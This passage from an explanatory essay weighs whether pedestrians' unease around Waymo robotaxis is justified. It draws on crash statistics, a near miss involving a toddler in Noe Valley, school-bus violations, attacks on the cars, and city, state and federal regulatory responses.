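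The record also covers only one company, Waymo. Teoh and colleagues say that their results apply only to the driverless cars they studied, and a pedestrian has no particular reason to assume that a competitor's cars would match them. In 2023 California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path.

A little of the reduction in crashes may be due to pedestrians' caution rather than the software. A third of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed said they let driverless cars go first. Safety could get worse as people relax, and worse still if they start to take advantage of the cars. Ten of those interviewed described people doing so, and one said that stepping off the kerb at the last second to make the cars stop had become "really fun". There is no sign of a decline so far, as the reduction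 was about as large after 271 million miles as after 57 million, although the software also changed over that time.

### Thirteen feet from a toddler

Crash statistics don't count incidents in which a pedestrian is frightened but not hit. One morning in late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while she and her father were crossing a street in San Francisco's Noe Valley, just as a Waymo began to move away from a nearby stop sign. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that the father rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between the car and the child. The car stopped about 13 feet (four metres) away. He thought she could easily have been killed. Waymo said its sensors had detected them both and the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

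The father said that the car displayed its signal for yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't wait to see whether it would stop, and hardly any parent would have. A display that works well for an adult deciding whether to cross can't do much in the second after a toddler falls over. If a human had been driving, he would still have run, but he could have asked the driver afterwards whether she had seen his daughter.

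Several other reports from the past year involve children. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes an investigation that NHTSA opened in January after a Waymo struck a child. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Texas officials had documented at least 19 cases in one school year of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses, sometimes while pupils were getting on or off. Waymo recalled the software.

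The CNN investigation that Maxwell summarised in June drew on records of hundreds of varied incidents. San Francisco residents had complained of close calls involving schoolchildren, crossing guards, wheelchair users and others. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but nobody has a comparable count of how often human drivers frighten crossing guards, so the complaints can't show whether a Waymo is more likely to frighten them than a human driver is.

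### When unease is fair

A pedestrian's unease is a reasonable response to risk if the danger is real, or if a careful person in the same place couldn't rule it out. By this standard, the father in Noe Valley had reason to be uneasy even if Waymo's account is entirely correct. So would a parent in Texas who had read about the school buses and then saw a Waymo approaching one. A fault in shared software gives people more reason to worry than one careless driver does, because every car in the fleet may repeat it. It also makes sense to be wary of a new operator with no record.

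A general fear of Waymos is less justified in pedestrians who step out calmly in front of human drivers, since human drivers injure pedestrians far more often per mile. These pedestrians have misjudged the risk, and better information ought to help.

Finding a driverless car eerie or feeling affronted by it is not a judgment about how dangerous it is, so a company can't correct these feelings with safety figures.

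Pedestrians' discomfort can be small compared with the harm the cars prevent. By Waymo's count, its cars have avoided one pedestrian injury crash for every 3.1 million miles they have driven. If they briefly unsettled one pedestrian per mile, a figure invented for illustration, they would cause about three million moments of unease for each crash avoided. Most people would probably accept that to spare somebody a broken leg or worse. But it doesn't excuse a company for ignoring the unease if smoother braking or a better signal could reduce it without making the cars less safe.

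### Attacks on robotaxis

People have slashed, smashed and burned robotaxis. These attacks seem to be strong evidence of hostility, but they are poor evidence of unease, because attackers walk right up to the car, which uneasy people usually avoid doing.

Other grievances often explain attacks on robotaxis better than awkward encounters at crossings do. In June 2025, people set several Waymos on fire in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, presumably not because of such encounters. An attacker may be angry about jobs, cameras or technology companies, or may only have noticed that there is no driver to get out and object. The car may still have a passenger, and *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that vandalism in San Francisco left one helpless and in grave danger.

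One finding suggests that unease may play some part in attacks on driverless cars. Nordhoff and colleagues found that people who felt safe around the cars were less likely to mention resisting them. But they counted attacks as resistance along with protests, critical posts on social media and changing direction to avoid a car, so the link may come entirely from people who changed direction.

### What cities and regulators have done

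Governments have mostly dealt with robotaxis' effects on traffic, emergency services and school buses. According to Barmann, San Francisco's mayor had to ask the state what could be done after robotaxis added to gridlock on 4 July. The mayor answers to local voters but doesn't control the permits. In Los Angeles, officials back a bill to penalise robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed national standards to keep the cars out of first responders' way. One Texas school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were arriving and leaving (McCarthy, 2025, *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation*).

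New California rules let police cite the company when a driverless car breaks the law, for example by failing to yield at a crosswalk. This partly restores the norm that someone answers for bad driving, though not on the spot. The rules also don't address cars that frighten people while driving legally.

For that, officials would need to know about near misses. San Francisco has begun to collect examples. In one video a city official showed the supervisors, a Cruise car accelerated towards two women and two children in a crosswalk, braked briefly and swerved around them. But many such events go unrecorded, according to The Frisc. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses to regulators, but their bill failed.

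The Noe Valley incident shows how much work this leaves to bystanders. It led to reports to Waymo, the police and the city's complaints line, and the parents also contacted the offices of the mayor and their district supervisor. A reporting law could have replaced some of this effort with a single entry in a public register. But lawmakers would first have to define a near miss, and the father and Waymo still disagree about whether this was one.
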